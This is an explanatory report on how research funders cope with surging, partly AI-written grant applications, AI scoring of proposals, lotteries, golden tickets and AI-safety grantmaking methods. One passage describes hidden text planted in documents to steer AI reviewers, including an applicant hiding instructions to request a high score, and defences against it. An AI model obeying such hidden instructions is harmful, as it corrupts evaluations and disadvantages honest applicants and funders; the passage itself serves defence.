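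The European Research Council's latest call for early-career researchers, which closed in October 2026, drew 7,710 proposals, 60 percent more than the year before, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit*. About one in 20 will win a grant. The Council had also widened eligibility from researchers between two and seven years past their doctorate to those up to ten years past it, according to ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*. This doubled the length of the window, which could explain the whole increase. But applications for the Council's Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers, rose 37 percent between 2024 and 2026 without any such change, so something else is also increasing applications. AI is an obvious possible cause, but a shortage of money elsewhere would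 have the same effect.

Reviewers' impressions don't settle the matter. Mari Moora, a former member of one of the Council's panels, told ERR News that quality had not risen with the number of applications and estimated that 60 percent of the text was AI-generated. She inferred this from how dull, poor and unoriginal the material was, which is weak evidence because researchers wrote proposals like that long before ChatGPT was released in 2022.

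### Proposals that resemble each other

The best evidence on AI-written text in grant proposals comes from Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*. They obtained about 5,700 confidential proposals that two large American universities had sent to the NSF and the NIH, including unsuccessful ones, and added 131,000 published awards. To detect AI writing, they had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021, before such tools were common, and noted which words became more or less frequent. They used these differences to estimate how much of each later abstract a model had written or revised.

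The estimates rose sharply from 2023. Abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no AI text and another in which models had changed roughly 10 to 15 percent of the sentences.

Abstracts with more AI text were closer in content to what the same agency had funded the year before. Funded projects with high AI use (the 75th percentile) ranked 4 or 5 places out of 100 lower for distinctiveness than those with low use (the 25th percentile). This probably reflects more than style, because the 2021 abstracts stayed about as distinctive when a model rewrote them.

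The same increase in AI use was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher at the NIH, but with no detectable difference at the NSF. Qian and colleagues compared each researcher's proposals with that researcher's others, so the result does not simply reflect better researchers using more AI. However, the study can't rule out that people use AI for their safer projects and write the ambitious ones themselves, and it measured AI use only in abstracts.

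Proposals may also be getting harder to tell apart. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* reports that only about 5 percent of proposals in the latest Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship evaluations scored below the 70 percent quality threshold, down from about 20 percent in previous years. Reviewers were good at identifying weak proposals but already struggled to rank good ones. If AI hides the flaws in weak proposals, reviewers can no longer reliably screen them out.

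AI-written proposals could greatly increase the number of reviews a funder needs. In the earlier example, real differences between proposals contributed 0.3 to the variance of scores and reviewers contributed 0.7. If polished prose hides half of the variance from real differences, the reliability of a single review falls from 0.3 to 0.15 / 0.85, or 0.18. The funder would then need six reviews per proposal to match the accuracy it used to get from three. With 57 percent more proposals as well, it would need about three times as many reviews in total. The loss of accuracy matters less if AI has improved the research plans and not just the writing, because a funder loses little by choosing badly among proposals that are all good.

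### Caps and bans

NIH (2025) limits each principal investigator to six applications per calendar year, starting with the receipt date of 25 September 2025. New applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions all count toward the limit. The agency said that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round, which could unfairly strain its reviewers. Forty proposals would take one person more than two years of full-time work at the NSF survey's average of 116 hours each.

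The cap is easy to enforce because nobody has to work out who used AI. The NIH acknowledged that relatively few investigators averaged more than six applications a year, so the cap stops extreme cases but does little to reduce the total number of applications. It would not limit a surge from many people each applying once.

Under the same notice, the NIH will not treat an application as the applicant's original ideas if AI has "substantially developed" the whole application or any section of it. If the agency detects AI text after making an award, it may refer the case for a misconduct investigation, withhold future awards or end the grant. The University of California, San Francisco now makes investigators certify that their applications comply, according to its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*.

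This rule is harder to apply because the notice sets no threshold for "substantially" and AI detectors make mistakes. The software that *Organization Science* used reportedly classifies human writing correctly 99.84 percent of the time. Even at that rate, if people had written all of 7,710 applications without AI, it would wrongly flag about 12. A funder could reasonably treat a flag as a reason to ask questions, but not as proof of misconduct.

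In April 2026, the president of the European Research Council proposed that unsuccessful applicants wait longer before reapplying, writing that panels which used to discuss between 50 and 150 proposals in a week now faced more than 250. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, arguing among other things that this would discourage early-career researchers. Within two weeks the Council had dropped the plan for all but its Synergy Grants for small groups, according to Times Higher Education's *If the ERC is the victim of its own success*. The protesters had a point, because scores depend so much on who reads the proposal that a ban based on a low score partly punishes bad luck, while a cap like the NIH's treats everyone alike.

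Rees and Wilsdon think bans on AI writing would be impossible to enforce. According to RoRI, they propose that funders use AI themselves, for example to shortlist applicants whose record is consistent with their claims. This would catch some bluffers but also favour people with a record to check. Rees and Wilsdon acknowledge the danger to early-career researchers and less established institutions. For an open call, it makes more sense to ask for evidence that a model can't easily supply, such as answers in a live interview about the research plan.

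### Can language models rank proposals?

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison so far. The researchers tested six models on 2,267 applications to four UKRI calls from 2023, two in the social sciences and two in engineering and physical sciences. The best was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized Google model. It scored each application ten times, with slightly different instructions, and the researchers averaged the scores.

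The rank correlation measures how closely the model's ranking of the applications matched the human experts' ranking. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| | Model and one human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewers | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Panel members | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The model agreed with outside reviewers nearly as well as they agreed with each other, but their own agreement was weak. Given two applications, the model would rank the one with the higher average human score first 57 to 61 percent of the time.

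The model did much worse against panel members, but that comparison is not quite fair. Panel members see the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, so some of their agreement comes from having read the same reviews. The model also saw only two sections of each application, without the budget or team description. The models tested were small enough to run on UKRI's own secure system. The strongest commercial models might do better, but nobody seems to have tested them on a comparable set of proposals.

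The figures for reviewers suggest that the model's ten averaged scores are worth roughly half a human reviewer, if we treat whatever reviewers agree on as quality and assume that the model's errors are unrelated to theirs. The average score of three reviewers would correlate with quality at 0.70. Replacing one of them with the model, and giving its score less weight, would lower this to 0.67, while using only two reviewers would lower it to 0.62. A funder that can't find a third reviewer should therefore consider using a model, though it would help less if it shared the reviewers' biases.

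Thelwall and colleagues suggest using models to help find the weakest applications. The la Caixa foundation in Spain already does this, with a quick human check before it rejects anyone. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* claims that AI can support decisions on a par with human reviewers' at a tenth of the cost. But the organisation was assessing its own process, and it receives only about 70 letters a year.

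### Do people defer to the machine?

Most funders that use AI promise that a person will make the decision. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested how people decide when they have AI advice. They worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social entrepreneurs, and randomly selected 48 of the 531 applications to its 2024 health challenge. OpenAI's GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each one.

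The screeners were 72 people connected with MIT Solve and 156 students and recent graduates. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no AI advice, the AI's verdict alone, and the verdict with a written explanation. An on-screen timer counted down two and a half minutes for each application. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the AI's recommendation.

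| AI recommendation | No advice shown | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail | 38% | About 60% | About 65% |
| All applications | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Screeners followed the AI's advice, experts about as much as students. Explanations increased agreement when the AI rejected an application on a matter of opinion, such as whether it was worth an outside reviewer's time. Without advice, screeners agreed with 24 percent of these rejections. Seeing the verdict raised agreement by about 20 percentage points, and seeing the verdict with an explanation raised it by about 32. On factual questions, such as whether the applicant had a prototype, explanations added nothing.

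Screeners can agree with the AI and still judge badly. The researchers had set GPT-4's pass mark so that it would reject more than half of the applications, and they call the exact level somewhat arbitrary. A different pass mark would have influenced the screeners differently. A later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that both groups with AI advice made better decisions than the group without it. However, the AI's explanations made screeners more likely to follow its advice but did not improve their decisions, and may have led them to reject more unconventional applications with high potential. That would be a serious drawback for an open call, which is held largely to attract unconventional ideas.

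Several screeners suggested forming an opinion before looking at the AI's. This takes longer, but without this step the human check may add little.

MIT Solve went on to use an AI tool in a live competition. The tool passed some applications, failed others and sent the doubtful ones to staff. When staff audited 80 of its decisions, they agreed with 70, according to MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* In eight of the other ten, the tool had passed an application that staff would have failed, which wastes some time later but doesn't exclude a deserving applicant. The tool had failed the other two applications. On a second look, staff agreed with it about one but not the other, though they didn't think the wrongly failed application would have reached the semifinals.

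This is encouraging, but MIT Solve does not report how many of the 80 were rejections, so we can't calculate how often the tool wrongly rejects an application. The tool's reasons were less reliable than its verdicts. Staff thought at least one of its stated reasons was wrong for 53 percent of the applications that both they and the tool rejected. A funder that automatically sent those reasons to applicants would mislead many of them about what to fix.

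### Confidentiality, hidden text and shared mistakes

Applications contain unpublished ideas, salaries and sometimes commercial secrets, and a funder that pastes them into a commercial chatbot shares all of this with another company. UKRI required Thelwall and colleagues to work on a system that it controlled and had cut off from the internet, so they could use only models that run offline. Only UKRI's technical staff could install software. A small foundation is unlikely to have a similar system, but it should at least find out whether the AI company keeps or trains on what it receives, and tell applicants before they apply that it will run their applications through a model.

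AI reviewers can also be manipulated, because a document can contain instructions that a person doesn't notice but a model reads. The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning used this to enforce a ban on AI reviewing. They hid text in the papers they sent to reviewers, telling any AI model to include certain phrases in its review. Authors also had to act as reviewers, and the organisers caught about 2 percent of them and rejected their papers, according to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*. An applicant could hide text in the same way to ask for a high score. A funder can reduce the risk by giving the model only the text a human reader would see, and by having a person read any application the model rates surprisingly highly.

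Funders that use the same AI model may all make the same mistake. In the earlier example of an excellent proposal, a single reader who kept the top quarter of applications would reject it 31 percent of the time. If the applicant tried three funders whose readers judged independently, all three would reject it only about 3 percent of the time. But if all three funders relied on the same model with similar instructions, and the model consistently scored that kind of proposal too low, the chance could be close to 31 percent. Running the model repeatedly and averaging the scores would not help, because averaging removes only the random part of its errors.

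Using several different models may not help much either. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) had models score 142 Swedish medical fellowship proposals from 1994. On average, the models' scores correlated at 0.34 with each other and 0.22 with the human reviewers' scores. This suggests that the models shared some scoring tendencies that the reviewers did not, though the sample is small.

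### The Corrigibility Research Fund's 2026 round

The Corrigibility Research Fund, the small fund mentioned earlier, is a useful case because its manager wrote down his own verdicts before consulting a model. He is an experienced alignment researcher but had never made grants. He planned to give away between $50,000 and $150,000. More than 100 applications arrived by email, with requests ranging from $1,000 to $300,000. He read them all and judged about 75 percent not promising, 15 percent promising and 10 percent very promising.

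He then had Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, assess 93 of them separately. The rest included obvious scams and applications he had already ruled out. Claude received an early draft of his written views on what to fund, researched each applicant, and gave one of the same three ratings with an explanation.

The two ratings were identical in 73 percent of cases. In another 6 percent, both were favourable but differed in degree. In the remaining 21 percent, only one rating described the applicant as promising, but the two were never at opposite ends of the scale.

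The manager went back to the applications where he and Claude disagreed about whether the applicant was promising at all. In about 13 percent of all cases, he agreed with Claude after more thought. In about 4 percent, he decided that Claude had missed something, so he added it to his written method and reran the assessment, and the new result matched his. In three marginal cases they still disagreed, and he overruled Claude. He also held video calls with a few finalists he was unsure about. The whole exercise with Claude took about 13 hours, and he was doing other things for much of that time.

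He warned readers not to be impressed by the 73 percent. He rejected about three-quarters of applicants, so, he pointed out, labeling every applicant "Not Promising" would have matched his decisions more often. A fairer test allows for agreement by chance. If he and Claude had each called about a quarter of applicants promising at random, they would have agreed on whether an applicant was promising about 63 percent of the time. They agreed 79 percent of the time, which is a bit over 40 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This is moderate agreement, and Claude had been given his criteria.

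The manager counted obviously AI-written text against an application. The applicant might be short of time or not fluent in English, which he considered weak reasons to mark them down. But they might also be unmotivated, unable to write anything better, or unable to see how bad the text was, or they might have just told an AI agent to find money. He did not object to people using AI to produce something that read like an expert's work. Many applications resembled each other, and the ones that excited him most did not belong to any large cluster.

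He admitted that this rule hurts outsiders who may be brilliant but don't know the field well enough to write a compelling application. He felt bad about this but saw no way to avoid it. A short call with applicants whose ideas seemed better than their writing might save some of them from rejection, but he only called people who had already passed the main screening.

His account is honest and unusually detailed, but it's one person's report on his own decisions. He knew which verdicts were Claude's and settled each disagreement himself. The emails he exported also included his replies to applicants, so Claude could sometimes see hints of his opinion, although most replies said only that he would keep the application in mind. We also can't tell whether he was right to change his mind in those 13 percent of cases. Claude may have corrected his mistakes, or he may have been persuaded by a fluent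 explanation, as the screeners at MIT Solve were. Another funder could learn more by removing its replies before running the model and asking a second person to settle the disagreements without knowing which verdicts were the model's.

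## Should chance or a single enthusiast decide the close cases?

Reviewers are poor at ranking proposals near the funding line, so a funder loses little by choosing among those proposals by lottery, as long as only a few are in the draw. Less evidence supports letting one enthusiastic reviewer overrule a panel. In a large test on conference papers, a lone supporter's high score added no detectable information beyond the panel's average score.

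### How a partial lottery works

In a partial lottery, reviewers score every proposal as usual. The funder then pays for the clear winners, rejects the clear losers and draws lots among the rest until the money runs out. A funder with 200 applicants and money for 20 might fund the ten with the best scores, reject the bottom 170 and draw ten names from the 20 in between.

Some funders have no automatic winners: reviewers decide only whether each proposal is good enough, and every proposal that passes enters the draw. This is simpler than drawing lots only for the close cases, but in the model from earlier sections it can lower the quality of the funded proposals much more. The table gives the average quality of the 20 funded proposals, in standard deviations above the pool's average, with three reviews per proposal and a single-review reliability of 0.3.

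| How the funder picks 20 of 200 | Average quality |
|---|---|
| Takes the 20 best scores | 1.32 |
| Takes the best 10 and draws 10 from the next 20 | 1.26 |
| Draws 20 from the best 40 | 1.05 |
| Draws 20 from the best 120 | 0.48 |

The narrow draw does little harm because the proposals in it have nearly equal scores. The widest draw discards most of what the reviewers learned. If reviewers share a bias, for example against newcomers, their ranking is less useful and these figures overstate the harm of a draw.

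### What four funders have done

The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only for close cases, using a method described in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021). A statistical model estimates each proposal's rank from the reviewers' scores, adjusting for how harshly each reviewer marks, and gives each estimate an uncertainty range. If there is money for 20 grants, the provisional funding line is the estimate for the 20th proposal. The foundation funds proposals whose whole range is above the line, rejects those whose whole range is below it, and draws lots among the rest.

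The foundation introduced this combination in 2022, according to the University of Zurich's *Rethinking the research funding allocation process*, but it had already drawn lots to break ties. In one March 2021 round, the draw affected only 9 of 278 proposals, according to the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*.

New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013 to award its Explorer Grants, which pay up to NZ$150,000 for unconventional health research. Three panel members read each anonymous application and vote yes or no on whether the idea is viable and could transform its field. Applications with at least two yes votes enter the draw. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) reports that from 2013 to 2019 the panels rejected 308 of 394 applications, and the lottery funded 56 of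 the remaining 86. The panels therefore made about nine in ten of the rejections.

The lottery was still running this year, and the University of Auckland's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas* (2026) lists seven winning projects. But the Health Research Council of New Zealand's *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025) state that the Council makes the final decisions in light of government priorities, so it is unclear whether the lottery result is still final. The government plans to abolish the Council and move its funding to a new body by 2028, according to eHealthNews.nz.

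From 2017, the Volkswagen Foundation used a draw in "Experiment!", a programme that gave up to €120,000 for risky research. A jury picked the best 15 to 20 proposals from a shortlist of 80 to 120. Staff then put all the eligible proposals into a lottery drum and drew the same number. Knoke reports in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that women's share of awards rose from one in six to one in four. The draw helped early-career researchers, and more of them are women.

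The British Academy holds the widest draw of the four. Since 2022, its Fellows have checked whether each application for a Small Research Grant, worth up to £10,000, is good enough, and all those that pass, about 60 percent, go into the draw. Choosing among them at random may sacrifice a good deal of quality, though less if the Academy can fund a large share of them.

Applications to the British Academy rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). In *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...?*, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) compared the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowships and estimated that the switch to partial randomisation brought in about 500 extra applicants a year. The rise was especially large among Asian and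 British Asian researchers. Emond works for the Academy.

Researchers of Asian heritage went from 13 to 19 percent of applications and from 11 to 17 percent of awards. At the old ratio of awards to applications, their share of awards would still have reached 16 percent, so nearly all the increase came from their larger share of applications. Interim figures in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* suggest that the draw itself mattered more. Non-white researchers went from 25 to 35 percent of applicants and from 19 to 34 percent of winners, and the change in applicants would account for only about half of that rise in awards. It's unclear why the two sets of figures differ on this.

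### When a draw funds the weaker proposal

A lottery among all proposals above a threshold can reject a proposal and fund one that is clearly worse. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) proposes a method called MERIT that prevents this.

Suppose a funder can afford two of four proposals. Three reviewers score each proposal out of 10, and an average of 5 or more passes the threshold. The last three columns give each proposal's chance of funding under three kinds of lottery. The smooth lottery is explained below.

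| Proposal | Scores | Threshold draw | MERIT | Smooth lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 8, 9 | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| B | 5, 7, 8 | 50% | 33% | 58% |
| C | 5, 5, 6 | 50% | 33% | 32% |
| D | 4, 5, 6 | 50% | 33% | 25% |

A's lowest score is higher than any score C or D received, so A "dominates" both. But in the threshold draw, all four have the same chance. Three of the six possible pairs of winners leave out A, and each of those three includes C or D, so half the time the funder rejects A and funds a proposal that A dominates.

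MERIT starts from the range of each proposal's scores. If one range lies entirely above another, the funder cannot fund the lower proposal without also funding the higher one. If two ranges overlap, the funder treats their order as unknown. Here, only B could be better than A, so A must be one of the best two. The other could be B, C or D.

MERIT then sets each proposal's chance of funding to give the best result in the worst case. It funds A and draws one of the other three at random, so it funds an average of 1.33 of the best two proposals, whatever the true order is. The threshold draw would fund an average of only 1. Funding A and B outright would get both of the best two if B is second best, but only one if C or D is.

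This is a cautious way to choose, because it ignores how far B's average is above C's. Goldberg and colleagues prove that a funder that fully trusts its statistical model never needs a lottery, because some fixed choice will do at least as well on average. This applies to the Swiss method too, since it relies on such a model. The case for drawing lots therefore depends on other benefits, such as protection against errors in the model, less bias or shorter meetings.

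The method used to calculate the ranges may matter more in practice than the choice of rule. On Swiss data from 2020, MERIT would have put 3.4 percent of proposals into a draw and the Swiss rule 3.7 percent. With a more cautious method applied to the same reviews, each rule would have put in 27 percent.

Under both rules, a larger budget can also have the odd effect of lowering an applicant's chances. If the funder in the example could afford only one grant, MERIT would give A and B a 50 percent chance each. With two grants, B's chance falls to 33 percent, because C and D join the draw. In the Swiss data, raising the number of grants from 89 to 90 under the Swiss rule cut some proposals' chances from 75 to 52 percent.

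### Smoother lotteries

Lotteries are supposed to reduce the effect of small differences in score, but those with fixed tiers can also magnify them. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) addresses this problem. In one of its examples, a funder with two grants and eight proposals funds the best one and draws lots between the next two. If one reviewer raises the fourth-best proposal's score by one point, that proposal joins the draw. Its chance rises from zero to one in three, and its two rivals' chances fall from one in two to one in three. In data from two machine-learning conferences, a one-point change in one review could change a paper's chance by more than 30 percentage points under either MERIT or the Swiss rule.

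Their solution is to let the chance of funding rise steadily with the score:

chance = w × score + b, but never below 0 or above 1

The funder chooses the slope w and then sets b so that the chances add up to the number of grants. In the table, each extra point of average score adds 20 percentage points to a proposal's chance. If one of B's reviewers raised their score by one point, B's chance would rise by only 5 percentage points.

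But this lottery can again reject A and fund D. With a steeper slope of 40 percentage points per point, A is certain to win, and the chances of B, C and D are 73, 20 and 7 percent. A steep slope protects the best proposals but makes each review matter more, so protecting them can conflict with limiting the influence of any one review. Goldberg and colleagues have not yet studied how reviewers or applicants would react to a smooth lottery. A small funder with a few close cases could get much of the benefit by giving the higher-scoring ones more tickets in the draw.

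### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would turn down. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given each reviewer in its Villum Experiment programme one golden ticket per round since 2017. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reports that the NSF has proposed trials of golden tickets in its 2027 budget request.

Suppose three reviewers give the two statisticians' proposal 9, 5 and 4. Its average of 6 is just too low to win, but the reviewer who gave it a 9 may be the only one who knows enough about trial design to see why it would work. Such splits are fairly common. Wang found that 53 of 239 unfunded proposals in one Swiss call had at least one reviewer who scored them above the funding line.

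On the other hand, the 9 may just reflect which reviewer happened to read the proposal. In the bell-curve model used earlier, only the average score matters for estimating quality, so a proposal scored 9, 5, 4 is exactly as promising as one scored 6, 6, 6. A golden ticket would help if excellent unusual ideas divided reviewers more than mediocre ones do. The evidence is mixed. Wang cites an experiment in which scores varied more for riskier invented proposals, but also a study of 49 journals in which reviewers disagreed about equally at every level of novelty.

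Wang tested the idea on 10,625 papers that ICLR, the machine-learning conference, rejected between 2017 and 2024. He compared rules for choosing which of them to add if the conference had accepted 10 percent more papers, and judged each rule by how often other researchers cited the chosen papers over the next two years. The table compares each rule with a random draw from all the rejected papers, in percentile points of the citation ranking of that year's submissions.

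| Rule for choosing rejected papers | Compared with a random draw |
|---|---|
| Highest average score (the runners-up) | +6.6 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 |
| Most disagreement | +1.9 |
| One reviewer far above the others | −1.1 |

The last two results are statistically indistinguishable from a random draw. The runners-up beat the papers with a lone supporter by 7.75 points (95 percent interval 4.35 to 11.09). Wang also compared 698 pairs of papers with the same average score, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who scored it above the estimated acceptance level, and found that citations barely differed between the two groups.

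The paper's title goes further than this evidence. To isolate the effect of a lone supporter, Wang measured the gap between a paper's two highest scores and removed the part that its average score could predict. The resulting rule therefore ignores how close a paper came to acceptance. A reviewer with only one ticket would probably use it on the rejected paper they liked best, which is closer to choosing by the highest single score. That method did almost as well as funding the runners-up. The study suggests that lone support adds little information beyond the average score, but it doesn't show that real golden tickets would do 7.75 points worse.

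The conclusion could reverse if reviewers' golden tickets reflect information that their scores don't, or if the funder wants rare breakthroughs. If 20 runners-up all lead to solid work, while 20 golden tickets lead to 19 forgettable projects and one major discovery, the runners-up may have more citations on average. Such a funder would still prefer the golden tickets. Wang measured only averages, and he could not trace citations for about 30 percent of the rejected papers, which may include some that a lone supporter was right about. He also studied finished papers, which are easier to judge than research plans.

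Villum Fonden's records could provide a better test, but the published study of its programme used interviews and surveys about risk and did not compare results. Actual grants provide some evidence for funding runners-up. Extra money from the US stimulus act let the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute fund 165 grants below its usual cut-off. These produced about as many citations per dollar as 458 grants above it. A funder with money left over can therefore fund the next proposals in its ranking with some confidence, and treat golden tickets as an experiment on a few awards.

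### Objections to lotteries

Close decisions are already partly arbitrary. In an Australian study that Wang cites, 59 percent of funded grants would sometimes have lost with a different set of reviewers. Critics at a Volkswagen Foundation conference in 2022 argued that scientific quality must always decide, and that anything else risks being arbitrary. The foundation points out that 60 percent of projects produced publications whether they were chosen by jury or by draw. This is weak evidence of equal quality, because its programme funded only 183 projects, at most about 90 of them by draw, and a real difference of 10 percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

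A funder that draws lots can still be accountable for who entered the draw and how it worked. The Swiss foundation draws papers from a glass jar in public, and the Volkswagen Foundation's legal adviser supervised its draws. New Zealand's Council used random numbers in a spreadsheet, which is less convincing because outsiders cannot tell whether somebody ran the draw twice. But the Council told applicants who lost the draw that their proposals were "fundable but not funded", which is more honest than inventing a weakness.

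Of the 126 applicants who responded to the New Zealand survey, 63 percent accepted the lottery for Explorer Grants and 25 percent did not. This probably overstates support, because winners were more likely to reply and 78 percent of them approved, compared with 44 percent of those the panel had rejected. Correcting for this lowers support among applicants from 2013 to 2018 to about 50 percent. Among the 2019 applicants, who did not yet know their results, support was 74 percent. Respondents were almost evenly split on using lotteries for other grants, and several wanted outstanding proposals to win automatically.

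Reviewers might take less care if they know that chance will settle the hard cases. Nobody seems to have measured reviewers' accuracy before and after a lottery began, but they have not used the draw to avoid decisions. Swiss fellowship panels left only 8 of 134 applications to chance, according to *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*, and some members' reservations about doing so eased over time. At the British Academy, around 60 percent of applications have passed the threshold in every round.

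The objection that lotteries save little work is stronger. If reviewers still read everything, a draw mainly shortens the panel's discussion of close cases. In New Zealand, 75 percent of respondents spent the same time on their applications as they would have without a lottery, and only 16 percent spent less, since they still had to persuade the panel first. New Zealand's Council has since stopped holding panel meetings for these grants, which should save its reviewers some time. The British Academy hoped to reduce the burden on its assessors, but with 1,100 applications instead of 600, they would have to spend about 45 percent less time on each to keep the total the same.

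A funder can save much more by holding the draw before the review. The German Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education asks for an outline of at most 1,500 characters, checks that it is eligible, and draws 500 applicants to write full proposals, according to Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’*. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this lowered costs. Among applicants, 49.6 percent preferred it and 47.8 percent preferred the conventional method. However, the draw ignores quality. If 1,000 people applied, it would eliminate half of the excellent proposals, while in the earlier model a single reader who kept the half they rated higher would lose only about 10 percent of them.

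## Who should decide: a panel, one expert or several funders?

When a fund averages several people's scores, one sceptic can stop a project, but when several funders decide separately, a project needs only one of them to support it. Averaging is safer for research that could do harm, while separate decisions are better at finding small or unusual projects. AI safety funders use both methods, and some rely on individual grantmakers or public comment. But many of the same people judge for several funds, so the funds' decisions are less independent than they appear.

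### Averaged scores

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) pays for work to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. According to its *Our grantmaking process*, the fund gives each application to a lead assessor, who writes up the project's benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scores it from −5 to +5. The fund then invites its other managers to read the application and assessment and add their own scores. It approves the grant if the average score exceeds a threshold, which it expects to set between 2.5 and 3.

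Suppose the lead assessor gives the two statisticians from the earlier example a 4, and two colleagues give them 3 and 1. The average is 2.67, so they would get the grant with a threshold of 2.5 but not with a threshold of 3. If the colleague who gave the 1 had been too busy to score, the average would have been 3.5 and they would have got the grant with either threshold.

Negative scores give a single manager a lot of power. If a project's average score must be above 2.5, one manager who thinks it would do serious harm can block it with a −5 even if three others give it the maximum of 5, because the average is then exactly 2.5. This is useful when the manager has spotted a real danger, but a manager who has misunderstood the project or dislikes a rival approach can block it in the same way.

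The other managers read the lead assessor's opinion before they score, which probably pulls their scores towards it, much as the AI's verdicts influenced the screeners at MIT Solve. Asking them for a provisional score before they read the opinion would reduce this effect.

The method can be fairly quick. The Long-Term Future Fund, which has the same head as the ARM Fund, scores applications similarly. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund paid 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, with a median response time of 29 days. It accepted 37 percent of applications, or half of those that were not desk-rejected. These figures are more than three years old, and a fund that had to reject nine applicants in ten would have harder choices.

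### One person's discretion

At DARPA and the agencies modelled on it, a programme director with technical expertise largely decides what to fund and treats reviewers' opinions as advice. Like a reviewer with a golden ticket, the director can back an idea with a mediocre average score, but the director chooses a whole portfolio and has to answer for the results.

Manifund, a charity that handles grants for other donors, does something similar on a small scale through its regrantors, who each have their own budget. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million. The average is about $15,000, compared with $37,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund, and some grants are tiny. In October 2025, Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, gave $900, less than a panel's time would have cost, so that a student could present his work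 at a conference.

Regrantors can also seek out projects. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, wrote that he had asked Forethought, a group that studies how society should handle superintelligent AI, to apply. He gave it $200,000, and four other regrantors added $165,000.

When individuals choose what to fund, money can still end up concentrated in a few groups, because people in the same field tend to know and admire the same ones. Of the roughly $2 million that regrantors gave between April 2025 and June 2026, Forethought alone received about 18 percent, and eight projects received more than half.

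Manifund limits the risk by giving each regrantor a fixed budget and publishing many of their reasons for grants under their names. Outsiders can then criticise a grant, but they learn nothing about the projects a regrantor rejected. The reasons can also rest on other people's private opinions. Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney, and wrote that colleagues had heavily influenced his view of it. He was right to say so, but readers still can't tell what the colleagues knew.

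### Several funders and one bill

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants for a few wealthy donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It asks several recommenders how the money should be spent, but does not average their opinions. Each recommender specifies a marginal value function for each application, which is their estimate of how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

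Suppose a recommender thinks a project's first $50,000 would pay for an essential researcher, and values each of those dollars at 10. Further dollars would pay for a better office, and the recommender values them at 2. If the recommender values dollars for a second project at 6, their money goes to the researcher first, then the second project, then the office. An algorithm takes the recommenders in turn and allocates some of each one's share to whatever that person values most at that point. A recommender who loves a project can therefore fund it even if nobody else is interested.

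In summer 2026, Oliver Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, which opens a version of this process to more donors. Habryka heads Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong. Donors can choose projects themselves or let one or more evaluators choose for them. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets, up to the amount both are willing to pay.

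For example, suppose Donor A has a budget of $1 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while Donor B has $3 million and would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, so A pays $25,000 and B pays $75,000. Only B is willing to fund the project beyond $100,000, so B also pays the last $50,000. The project gets $150,000, of which B pays $125,000.

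Without a rule like this, both donors might pay in full. The project would then get $250,000, $100,000 more than even B wanted. Or each might wait for the other to pay, and the project would get nothing.

The rule gives A a reason to hide its interest. If A dropped out, B would pay the whole $150,000 and A could spend its $25,000 on something else. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people can game the process to some extent, but thinks that others would notice. He has been an SFF recommender four times and is an evaluator on the new platform. Participants can see evaluators' priorities by default, and whenever one donor changes an allocation, the others may respond. This may work among a few dozen people who expect to deal with each other again, but may work less well if the platform grows.

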